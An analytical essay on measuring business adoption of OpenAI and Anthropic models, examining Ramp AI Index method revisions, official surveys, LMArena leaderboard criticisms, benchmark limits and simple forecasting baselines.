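Payment records show that a company will pay for AI, which app downloads and forum praise can't show because both are free. Ramp's clients pay suppliers with its corporate cards or through its bill-payment service, so Ramp can see which of them paid OpenAI or Anthropic in a given month. Its monthly AI Index is probably the best public check on forum counts and app charts, but it also contains errors. In June 2026, a change of method raised its estimate of OpenAI's share of business customers by about seven percentage points and changed the month in which it showed Anthropic taking the lead.

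### How the Ramp AI Index works

When a firm pays an AI company through Ramp, it uploads the receipt or bill. Ramp's software identifies AI products from the supplier's name and the items listed. A firm that paid a lab any amount that month counts as one of that lab's customers. The index began in 2025 with Ramp's records from just over 30,000 firms, and by October 2026 it used records from more than 85,000.

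The index leaves out free tools and AI accounts that employees pay for themselves. This matters most for Google, which the index can't fairly rank against the other two labs. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* put Google at 4.3% of businesses in December 2025, but noted that many more were probably using Gemini free with Google Workspace, Google's email and office software. The index may also miss some of Anthropic's customers, because a firm that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud pays Amazon, and the bill may not show what the firm bought.

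OpenAI has objected that the index misses its biggest deals. "These are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card," a spokesperson told Axios for *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*. The objection is wrong to imply that Ramp counts only card payments, since it also counts invoices and bank transfers. But a multinational with its own purchasing system may never pay a bill through Ramp. The index's category for large businesses starts at 100 employees, according to Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), so it reveals little about the very largest companies.

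Ramp's clients also differ from other firms. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) found that 80% of venture-funded clients paid for AI in March, compared with 45% of those without institutional investors. Anthropic led OpenAI by 66% to 59% among venture-funded clients, while OpenAI led by 35.2% to 30.6% among all clients.

Given those adoption rates and the overall rate of 50.4%, venture-funded firms made up at most about 15% of the sample. Their share of all American firms is much smaller than 15%. If Ramp's other clients were typical of American firms without venture funding, OpenAI's true lead in March was up to two percentage points wider than the index showed.

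### The month Anthropic took the lead

Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reports that 35.8% of Ramp's businesses paid OpenAI and 14.3% paid Anthropic in October 2025. A year later, Ramp's economist Kharazian reported 40.6% for OpenAI and 44.8% for Anthropic. These figures don't form a continuous series because Ramp changed its method in between.

| Month | Method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Any AI supplier |
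|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Old | 35.8% | 14.3% | 44.8% |
| December 2025 | Old | 36.8% | 16.7% | 46.6% |
| January 2026 | Old | 35.9% | 19.5% | 46.8% |
| March 2026 | Old | 35.2% | 30.6% | 50.4% |
| April 2026 | Old | 32.3% | 34.4% | 50.6% |
| April 2026 | New (inferred) | 39.6% | 38.5% | – |
| May 2026 | New | 39.5% | 41.0% | – |
| June 2026 | New | 39.5% | 42.4% | – |
| August 2026 | New | 39.5% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
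| September 2026 | New | 40.6% | 43.8% | 55.9% |
| October 2026 | New | 40.6% | 44.8% | 56.8% |

April appears twice because of the revision. In May 2026, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* announced that Anthropic had moved ahead for the first time in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. A month later, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* introduced a new method that was meant to capture more of what large companies pay the two labs. It put Anthropic at 41% in May, up 2.5 points from April, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1. OpenAI can't have fallen to 39.5% from 32.3%, so Ramp must have recalculated April as well:

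Anthropic in April = 41.0 − 2.5 = 38.5%

OpenAI in April = 39.5 + 0.1 = 39.6%

Under the new method, OpenAI was still about 1.1 points ahead in April, and Anthropic passed it in May. Ramp's announcement didn't give the recalculated April figures, so the April gap had to be worked out by subtraction, but rounding could change it by only about 0.15 points. However, Ramp described Anthropic in the same announcement as "remaining the leader".

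A month's difference hardly matters to someone choosing a supplier, but it matters a lot when testing whether forum posts or search data moved before business customers did. A signal that seemed to lag the change by two weeks might now seem to lead it by two weeks.

The revision also suggests that OpenAI's complaint was partly justified. If the new figures are right, the old method missed about 18% of OpenAI's customers and 11% of Anthropic's in April. That difference was enough to turn a 2.1-point lead for Anthropic into a deficit.

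Joining the old and new figures gives a misleading picture of the year from October 2025 to October 2026. The joined figures show a gain of 4.8 points for OpenAI, but it lost 3.5 points by the old method up to April and gained 1.0 by the new method after that, for a net loss of 2.5. Calculated the same way, Anthropic's gain falls from 30.5 points to 26.4. OpenAI's net loss is uncertain, because the decline comes entirely from months for which only the old method's figures are available here, and that method missed more of OpenAI's customers.

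Ramp still makes smaller revisions to its figures. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* first put August at 43.8% for Anthropic and 39.8% for OpenAI, and Ramp later lowered both figures by 0.3 points. The gap stayed the same, but the revision was about as large as Anthropic's reported gain for the month.

### Why more customers doesn't mean more revenue

The labs' customer shares overlap because a firm can pay both. In January 2026, Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Both labs were losing about 4% of their business customers a month, so there was no sign of a mass departure from OpenAI. Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding it as a second supplier.

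Many firms still paid both labs in October. The two labs' shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is about half of the firms that paid for AI. Anthropic's 4.2-point lead comes entirely from firms that paid only one of the two.

The customer count also doesn't reflect how much each firm spends. In October, the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the median among the top 1% of firms was about $10,200. Kharazian reported that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two labs' revenue from Ramp's clients. Many of these firms are venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services, so their spending may rise and fall together.

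Suppose 1,000 firms together spend $100,000 a month on two labs, and ten of the firms account for $80,000 of it. Lab A gets 60% of what the other 990 firms spend but only 30% of what the ten biggest spend. Its revenue is $12,000 plus $24,000, or 36% of the total, even though it may have more customers. If one of the ten moves its $8,000 from Lab B to Lab A, Lab A's revenue share rises to 44%, while its customer count changes by one at most.

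Some of the biggest customers also resell the models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* attributed nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue to the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's S-1, which attributes about 25% to the five largest customers combined, so the PYMNTS figure may be older. A firm that uses Claude only through Cursor pays Cursor, so Ramp wouldn't count it as an Anthropic customer.

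In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had about 10% more customers on Ramp than OpenAI did. Its annualised revenue was $65 billion, roughly 60% more than OpenAI's, which was just over $40 billion according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison. Different accounting explains part of the revenue gap, but the gap would probably be wider if it excluded consumer subscriptions, which Ramp's data doesn't cover.

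### Spending figures that disagree

Ramp also measures spending on tokens, which should track revenue more closely than a customer count does. In October, businesses' token spending grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, but the share of businesses that were customers rose by 1.1 percentage points for Anthropic and did not rise for OpenAI. A lab can add customers faster than its rival while spending on its tokens grows more slowly, because most new customers spend little at first.

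Ramp's weekly figures give a completely different impression of the same month. They compare the week ending 23 October with the week ending 25 September:

| | Week ending 25 September | Week ending 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of token spending | 51.3% | 60.5% |
| OpenAI's share of token spending | 44.2% | 35.1% |

Total token spending rose by 8.9% between those weeks. Together with the shares, this implies that spending on Anthropic rose by about 28% and spending on OpenAI fell by about 14%. The monthly and weekly figures can both be right if spending varies widely from week to week, which is plausible when a few firms account for so much of it. But someone who looked only at the weekly table would have concluded that OpenAI was losing badly, even though token spending on OpenAI grew faster than spending on Anthropic that month.

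Price cuts also make spending records harder to interpret. The average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 42% between the two weeks, from 80 to 46 cents per million. Ramp's figures imply that OpenAI handled about 27% more tokens in the later week, even though its share of spending fell.

The token figures come only from clients that use Ramp's software for managing AI bills. Ramp says they aren't representative of all the AI spending it records, though the results point in a similar direction. How well the spending data match the companies' reported revenues depends on the week chosen. In the October week, spending on Anthropic was 1.7 times spending on OpenAI, the same as the ratio of their reported third-quarter revenues, but four weeks earlier it was 1.2 times.

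Late payments can change the trend too. In September, Ramp reported that spending per employee among the top 1% of firms had fallen 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Its later table gives $8,568 for August, which is higher than the $7,976 it had reported for July. Ramp had presumably raised July's figure again too, since SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) still dated the peak to July. Ramp had warned that its estimates for this small group were volatile and might change.

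SaaStr compared that peak with Anthropic's amended S-1 and concluded that the company's growth in dollars had stalled too. The accounts do show a slowdown, with quarterly revenue rising by about $5.4 billion in the third quarter after rising by about $6.9 billion in the second. Ramp's data therefore seem to have picked up a real change among big spenders. But revenue still grew by 46% in the third quarter, so an analyst who used the dip in spending per employee to forecast Anthropic's sales would have been far too pessimistic.

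### Ramp and the official surveys

Official surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI can show how unusual Ramp's clients are, but they can't check Ramp's ranking of the labs. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use at between 17% and 20% of firms from December 2025 to early May 2026. Ramp's figure for April was 50.6%.

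The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the previous two weeks, while Ramp looks for any payment for AI during a month. The person who answers the survey for a firm may not know about a colleague's subscription, or may think it too minor to mention. But Ramp leaves out free tools, which should lower its figure.

Firm size doesn't explain the gap either. Both sources weight every firm equally, and even among Ramp's clients with fewer than 25 employees, half paid for AI in September. Much of the difference must come from which firms use Ramp. If the Census Bureau's figure were exactly right and both sources measured the same thing, a firm that used AI would be about four times as likely to be in Ramp's sample as one that didn't. Ramp has called it "a fair criticism" that its clients may be more likely to adopt AI.

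The official figure isn't necessarily right, though. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and measured use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Ramp had argued for nearly a year that the old question missed too much. The Census Bureau had also interviewed people who answered no even though their firms used AI for hiring or accounting.

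Ramp was right about the question, but correcting it closed only a small part of the gap. The new wording may also miss some use. In Europe, where a survey names eight specific AI technologies, about five times as many firms report using AI for any purpose as for production. The St. Louis Fed calculated that the same ratio would have put American use at 34% in early 2025, twice what the new question found later that year. The European survey's list may remind people of tools they would otherwise forget.

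Other surveys produce higher figures partly because they count workers instead of firms. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. The table also includes a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which weighted the bureau's results by employment.

| Survey | What the percentage counts | Result |
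|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firms use AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firms use language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firms use any AI | 78% |

Suppose nine firms with five employees each don't use AI, and one firm with 500 employees does. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but 92% of the workers are at a firm that does. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 provide more than half of all jobs, so the measured adoption rate depends heavily on whether firms are weighted equally or by number of employees.

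Allen thought the spread probably came mainly from differences in the samples and in what each survey counts. However, weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment raises its figure from 18% to only 32%, so most of the gap between 18% and 78% must have other causes. Respondents to the Survey of Business Uncertainty are senior executives, who may know more about their firms' use of AI. Allen pointed out that they may also feel pressure to report it.

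A survey of large organisations can produce a higher figure. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third of the respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

In October 2026, the St. Louis Fed announced that it had added 14 of Ramp's series to FRED, its widely used public database, where they appear alongside official statistics. The announcement, *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), presented the index as showing that more than half of all businesses paid for AI, but that share was for Ramp's clients. TechInformed, citing a government working paper, reported that the latest Census Bureau figure was just over 21% of firms for the second quarter.

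## Whether popularity follows capability

Ramp's records show which labs businesses pay, but not why. A firm may choose a model because it is the best one, because it is cheap, or because the firm's cloud contract already includes it. If capability decided most of these choices, ranking models by use would also rank them by capability. In 2026, capable models attracted a large share of spending, but the most capable ones were often little used.

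### Evidence that buyers notice quality

A developer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing a name in the code, so habit should affect the choice of model less there than elsewhere. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found in OpenRouter's data that use of a new model rises fast and settles within weeks. Many apps also used several models at once, which makes it easy to move work to whichever does it best. But some releases mainly attracted new users, while others took work from rival models. A new model's growth therefore doesn't always mean that people compared it with an old one and preferred it.

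Buyers also pay more for better models. In the data that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $1.94 per million tokens and was among the most used models. Qwen 2 7B, a small Chinese model, cost about 5 cents and was used far less. If price were all that mattered, buyers would have used Qwen more.

Ramp made a similar argument about the whole market in *Business AI adoption flatlines*, from December 2025. It noted that adoption had grown rapidly that year while the models improved a lot, and suggested that growth had stopped because the effect of that improvement had faded. This is weaker evidence, since the labs' prices and sales efforts also changed during the year.

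Users can also notice when a product gets worse, as they did with the Claude Code faults that Anthropic's own tests missed. But they were comparing one product with how it had worked before, which is easier than ranking the products of five labs.

### The best model on the market, and few buyers

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of popularity not following capability. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, published in August 2026, called it the best-performing model on the market. About a month after its launch, it made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending on its models.

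Each of these percentages is a share of one lab's sales. 方 (2026), in *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*, reported them as shares of all tokens and all spending, which would mean that Sol brought in about twice as much money as Fable. By Ramp's own count, Fable brought in about 75% as much as Sol in July. The two results fit together if Ramp's clients spent more on Anthropic's models (A) than on OpenAI's (O):

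0.114 × A = 0.75 × 0.23 × O, so A/O ≈ 1.5

The ratio is approximate because the percentages and the July comparison may cover slightly different weeks.

Kharazian concluded that Fable's extra performance wasn't worth its price of roughly $10 per million tokens, twice Sol's. That probably explains part of Fable's low share. But the model was also new, the American government had briefly blocked its release, and Anthropic was rationing it. In July, according to Willison (2026), subscribers could use at most half of their weekly limit on Fable, and Anthropic kept postponing the date when it would remove the model from their plans. Ramp's figures cover purchased tokens, so they presumably miss use under those subscriptions. However, the sample leaned towards technology firms, and Ramp thought that Fable's share among ordinary businesses was even lower.

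The alternatives were also nearly as good. Willison described Sol as "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model", Mythos being the version of Fable that Anthropic restricts to selected customers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic said its Claude Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the cost. The best model can therefore sell poorly even when buyers care a great deal about capability, as long as the second-best model is close behind and much cheaper.

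### Frontier models' share of tokens and of spending

Ramp also groups each lab's most capable models as "frontier" models. In its September release, Ramp put Opus, Fable and Sol at 45% of tokens, down from a peak of 53% in August but higher than at the start of July. In November, Kharazian reported that frontier models, which by then included OpenAI's Astra, accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%.

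The headline figures for frontier models' market share, 45% and then 69.5% two months later, can't be compared directly because the first is a share of tokens and the second is a share of spending. If a group of models handles 45% of tokens and each of its tokens costs three times as much as the others, it accounts for about 71% of spending.

The drop in token share after August may reflect companies cutting costs rather than a lower opinion of the frontier models. Ramp had heard from companies that were making cheaper models the default for all staff. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Uber capped employees' use of AI after spending its annual Claude Code budget in four months. An engineer at such a company may use Claude less while still considering it the best tool available.

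Price cuts can also make a model more popular. OpenAI's finance chief said in September that the company had cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% since launch, according to Fortune (2026). 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since the previous December, while demand for high-margin frontier models had grown half as fast.

However, some apparent moves away from expensive models are the result of price cuts. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, followed OpenRouter's daily figures from early August and at first found that weekly use of models priced at $5 or more per million input tokens had fallen by 34%, or 1.53 trillion tokens, while total use grew by 68%. But one lab had cut one model's price from $5 to $2.50, and four days later to $2. Those cuts alone moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week out of the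 top price band. Counting that model at its original price, use in the band rose by 2%.

The size of the expensive tier depends on whether an analyst sorts models by input price or output price. By input price, about 80% of tokens went to models under $1 per million tokens and 3.3% to models at $5 or more. When Selland sorted the same traffic by output price, the shares were 57% and 10.5%.

Speed also matters. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. But it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and took more than four minutes to produce its first word. That may be fine for checking a large program overnight, but developers of a customer-service chatbot can't make people wait four minutes for a reply, so they would choose another model even if Fable were free.

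Other causes of popularity have nothing to do with the model. Distribution helps Gemini, and publicity helped DeepSeek and Sora. President Trump's order forced federal agencies to drop Claude, whatever they thought of it. Data rules can also keep a bank or hospital from using a foreign company's model if they forbid sending records to that company.

### What the tests say, and who uses the winners

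A comparison of popularity with capability also needs a trustworthy measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. In its original form, the index gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted them to the published results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This lets Epoch AI compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark, provided other models link the benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's later move to a method that gives better-justified ranges of uncertainty.

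Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the index scores of three leading models in autumn 2026. The table shows two of these scores beside the same models' later results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules a model has to work out for itself. Mowshowitz quoted the ARC-AGI-3 results in November.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
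| Epoch index, all benchmarks | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Fable 5.1, 164 |
| Epoch index, software engineering | GPT-6 Astra, 164 | Fable 5.1, 167 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% | Fable 5.2, 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% | – |

OpenAI leads in the first row and Anthropic in the second, and the winner on ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether a specially adapted setup counts. So there was no single "most capable lab" for popularity to follow. A company that mainly writes software had reason to prefer Fable 5.1 even though Astra had the higher overall score.

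In late October, none of Lee's three models (the third is GPT-5.6 Sol, at 162) was among the ten most used on OpenRouter for the week or the month. OpenAI's only entry was GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, and Anthropic's only entry was Claude Opus 5.5. That month, frontier models accounted for more than two-thirds of spending in Ramp's data. OpenRouter and Ramp have different customers, but they also use different units, and OpenRouter's token counts would have been a much worse guide to which models were capable than Ramp's dollar figures.

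Tunguz, an investor, calculated that the six models that accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's volume in one August week delivered about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. The 77% compares scores on an index, so it doesn't mean that the cheap models could do 77% of the work. A model that scores slightly below the top might handle every invoice a company receives but fail every time at a difficult engineering task.

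METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR (2026) had also measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

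The problem grew as the models improved. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to what the model could do. By November, METR researchers were reporting that capabilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Usage is a poor substitute when tests can't separate the leading models, because it was already a poor guide to differences at the top when tests could still measure them.

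A high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A business that doesn't use the top-scoring model may know something about its own work that the index doesn't measure.

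### A popularity contest with the names hidden

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is somewhere between a test and a popularity count. Visitors type any question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because the names are hidden and the site is free to use, brand, habit and price don't affect the vote. But the voters are self-selected, and they may prefer a pleasant, well-formatted answer to a correct one. They can also judge only what they can read in a few minutes, so their votes can hardly test a model's ability to work alone for ten hours.

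The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for the strength of each opponent. On the scale it uses, a model with score R₁ should beat one with score R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that a few large labs had an unfair advantage on Chatbot Arena. They combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the site let some labs test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

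Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. If 27 equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. The inflation should fade if the site then rates the released model on new votes alone. But if the versions do differ, the lab also learns which one voters like, and that advantage lasts.

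Large labs also received more of LMArena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When the team raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses questions from the same site, so this shows that a lab can train for the site's questions, but not how many places a model would gain in the live ranking.

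The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can make the scores less reliable, because the Bradley–Terry model compares AI models through shared opponents. If an old model stops being matched against others while the questions and opponents change, its score is no longer comparable to a new model's.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller lab whose models compete on the site, and they acknowledged that their own experience there had prompted the study. LMArena's operators rejected much of the study. They said that every lab was free to submit more models, so a lab that tested fewer hadn't been treated unfairly, and that they had been open since March 2024 about testing models before release. Ion Stoica, one of the founders, told TechCrunch that the study contained "inaccuracies". The operators also argued that it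 made no sense to publish scores for models that the public couldn't try. They were more receptive to the complaint about unequal exposure and said they would change how the site picks models for comparison.

LMArena had tightened its rules earlier that month, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. That version took second place, but the different version Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it. The ranking best measures how much visitors like a model's answers, which a lab can improve without making the model better at anything else.

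### Models that outsiders can't use

All these signals, including the votes, depend on people having access to a model. A lab may have a much stronger model that only its own staff can use, and that model would not affect the counts of downloads, tokens or payments.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company dropped a planned October release because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. In late October, OpenRouter listed a cheaper model from the same family, GPT-6.1 Terra, as new. An analyst could have seen that developers were trying GPT-6.1, but not that OpenAI had built a more advanced version. Astra's absence was not evidence about its capability either, since OpenAI had held it back because of its alignment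 results.

Anthropic has limited some capable models to a few customers. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. Their use may have added to Anthropic's revenue, but outsiders could not have separated that revenue from the rest. Two months later, Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's tests had solved.

Outside evaluators can narrow this gap. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The assessment became public on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later, and until then every usage signal for Anthropic reflected older models. METR's assessment wasn't completely independent, since Anthropic supplied some of the information and could suggest edits to the summary, though METR approved the final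 text.

Anonymous trials like Space Bunny Alpha's are a partial exception. That model processed 46.9 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the month to late October, the third-highest total, even though outsiders had to guess whose it was.

### Capability claims that usage can support

Sustained, paid use is good evidence that a model does certain jobs well enough. Developers who send DeepSeek trillions of tokens a week could easily choose another model, so DeepSeek's cheap models must be adequate for much of that work. This sets a minimum for the models' capability but doesn't show how well they would do harder work, which the same developers may be sending to Claude.

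Usage can also support a claim that one model is better than another for a particular kind of work, if the two cost about the same, are equally easy to get and have both been available for a while. The best comparisons are probably between successive versions from one lab at the same price. If customers can keep the old version and most are still using the new one two months later, they probably find it better. Early growth is not enough evidence, because almost any new model grows quickly from close to zero. Use of Claude Opus 5.5 and use of GPT-6 Luna, for example, each grew by more than 999% in OpenRouter's monthly figures for October. Fradkin found that use settles within weeks, which suggests how long to wait before comparing models.

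A claim that one lab has the most capable model needs evidence besides popularity. The difference between the top two models may matter only for a few very difficult tasks, which make up a tiny share of anyone's token use. Even spending can mislead, because firms may buy more capability than they need. Selland points out that usage data show how much capability buyers chose, and that few people get into trouble for choosing the expensive option. To find out how much they needed, Selland proposes running real business tasks, such as sorting documents or extracting data from them, on models at every price. The pass mark for each task would be public before anyone saw the results, and the cheapest model to reach it would show how much capability the task required.

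## What the signals add to a forecast

Forecasts about AI labs mostly concern one of four things: how many businesses will pay each lab next month, how much each lab will earn next year, which lab will have the best model on a given date, and when AI will be able to do some major new kind of work. A signal that helps with one may be useless for another. For example, a jump in new business customers matters a lot for next month's customer count but hardly affects revenue. SaaStr calculated that about 600 typical firms with 100 employees together spend as much on AI as one firm of that size in the top 1%.

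### A baseline for next month's adoption

Next month's adoption is the easiest of the four to test, because Ramp publishes a new figure every month. Two simple baselines are to predict that Anthropic's share of businesses won't change, or that it will change by the same amount as the month before. The table shows both for Ramp's original series, which began the period at 14.3% in October 2025 after a rise of 2.1 points.

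| Month | Anthropic's share | "No change" misses by | "Repeat the last change" misses by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 15.1% | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 3.8 | 2.4 |

For December and January alone, "no change" missed by 2.2 points on average and "repeat the last change" by 1.0. An analyst with only the four figures from October to January could have compared the two rules on little more than those two months, which is very weak evidence. Even if the rules were equally good, one of them would be more accurate in both months half the time.

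The February figure, from Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, and the two after it make the result more convincing. Over all six months, the first rule missed by about 3.4 points on average and the second by about 1.5. The second rule also did better in four of the five months from June to October, under Ramp's revised method, but growth had slowed, so the average misses were closer, at 0.8 points for the first rule and 0.6 for the second.

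For OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, "no change" was a better forecast than "repeat the last change". From November to January, it missed OpenAI's share by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.4, because the share kept going down and up again. To improve a forecast, a signal therefore has to be more accurate than the last known figure for OpenAI and more accurate than the trend for Anthropic.

Forum opinion has a mixed record against these baselines. In October 2025, Codex beat Claude Code on the Reddit dashboard, which was a reason to expect less growth for Anthropic than the trend implied. Lowering the forecast would have made it more accurate in November, when the trend was too high, but less accurate in each of the next four months, when the trend was too low.

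The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 would have been more useful. Anthropic's monthly gain fell from 6.2 points in March to 3.8 in April, so a forecaster who lowered the April forecast slightly because of the complaints would have been more accurate than one who followed the trend. A forecaster who expected Anthropic to lose customers would have done worse than both. In May, Ramp listed the decline in Claude's quality among three problems facing Anthropic, but Anthropic's share rose another 2.5 points that month under the revised method.

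Ramp has also made a forecast that outsiders can check. In its release on March's data, Ramp wrote that "at this pace" Anthropic would overtake OpenAI within two months. Anthropic did so in April by the original method and in May by the revised one. The forecast was good, but the trend alone was enough to make it. OpenAI's lead had shrunk from about 11 points to 4.6 in one month, and a second fall of that size would have put Anthropic ahead in April.

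In the same release, Ramp also claimed that the broader market follows early adopters by a few months. Anthropic already led among venture-funded firms and in software, finance and professional services, so Ramp expected OpenAI to lose its lead in the other sectors too. In May, Ramp's economist said that OpenAI was still ahead among those other firms but by a shrinking margin, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic now has more business customers than OpenAI according to Ramp data* (2026). The shrinking margin partly supports Ramp's forecast. Anthropic's overall lead adds little support, since it could have come from gaining more customers in the sectors where Anthropic was already ahead.

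First-time buyers' choices seemed to be another early sign of Anthropic's growth, but they probably accounted for little of it. In February, Anthropic won about 70% of the contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time. But the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only 0.8 points that month, while Anthropic's share rose by 4.9, so most of its new customers had probably paid for AI before.

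### OpenRouter as an early indicator

OpenRouter's daily figures could show a change weeks before Ramp's monthly ones do. TechCrunch noted in May 2026 that OpenAI had last ranked above Anthropic on OpenRouter's leaderboard in December 2025. Anthropic took the lead on Ramp four or five months after December, so OpenRouter looks like a useful early indicator.

The lead time depends on the unit, though. Marshall reports that OpenRouter users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September 2026, for the first time since February 2024. Anthropic had therefore led on OpenRouter spending for about two years before it led in Ramp's customer count. Anyone who took the spending lead as a sign that Anthropic was about to overtake OpenAI among American businesses would have been wrong throughout 2024 and 2025. Ramp reports that OpenAI's adoption was accelerating faster than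 any other lab's during 2025.

OpenAI's return to first place in September gives a cleaner test, because the later Ramp figures weren't known at the time. In Ramp's September figures, OpenAI gained 1.1 points and Anthropic about a quarter of a point, which fits the signal. In October, Anthropic gained 1.1 points and OpenAI none, which left Anthropic's lead at 4.2 points, slightly wider than August's 4.0. Token spending doesn't settle the question, because Ramp's monthly and weekly figures for October pointed in opposite directions.

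The table lists the changes of leader on OpenRouter and what Ramp's data showed afterwards.

| Change on OpenRouter | What followed on Ramp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads OpenAI on spending from early 2024 | Anthropic leads in customers from April or May 2026 | Right, but two years early |
| Anthropic stays above OpenAI on the leaderboard after December 2025 | The same event | Right, four or five months early |
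| Chinese models lead American ones on tokens from about late April 2026 | In August, 3.6% of businesses used platforms that offer such models | No large shift by August |
| OpenAI leads Anthropic on spending in September 2026 | Anthropic's customer lead is slightly wider by October | Miss so far |
| Google leads Anthropic on spending in late November 2026 | No figures yet | Undecided |

The first two rows share one outcome, so they count as only one success for OpenRouter. The September signal could still prove correct. If it takes as long as the leaderboard's did, OpenAI would pass Anthropic on Ramp in January or February 2027.

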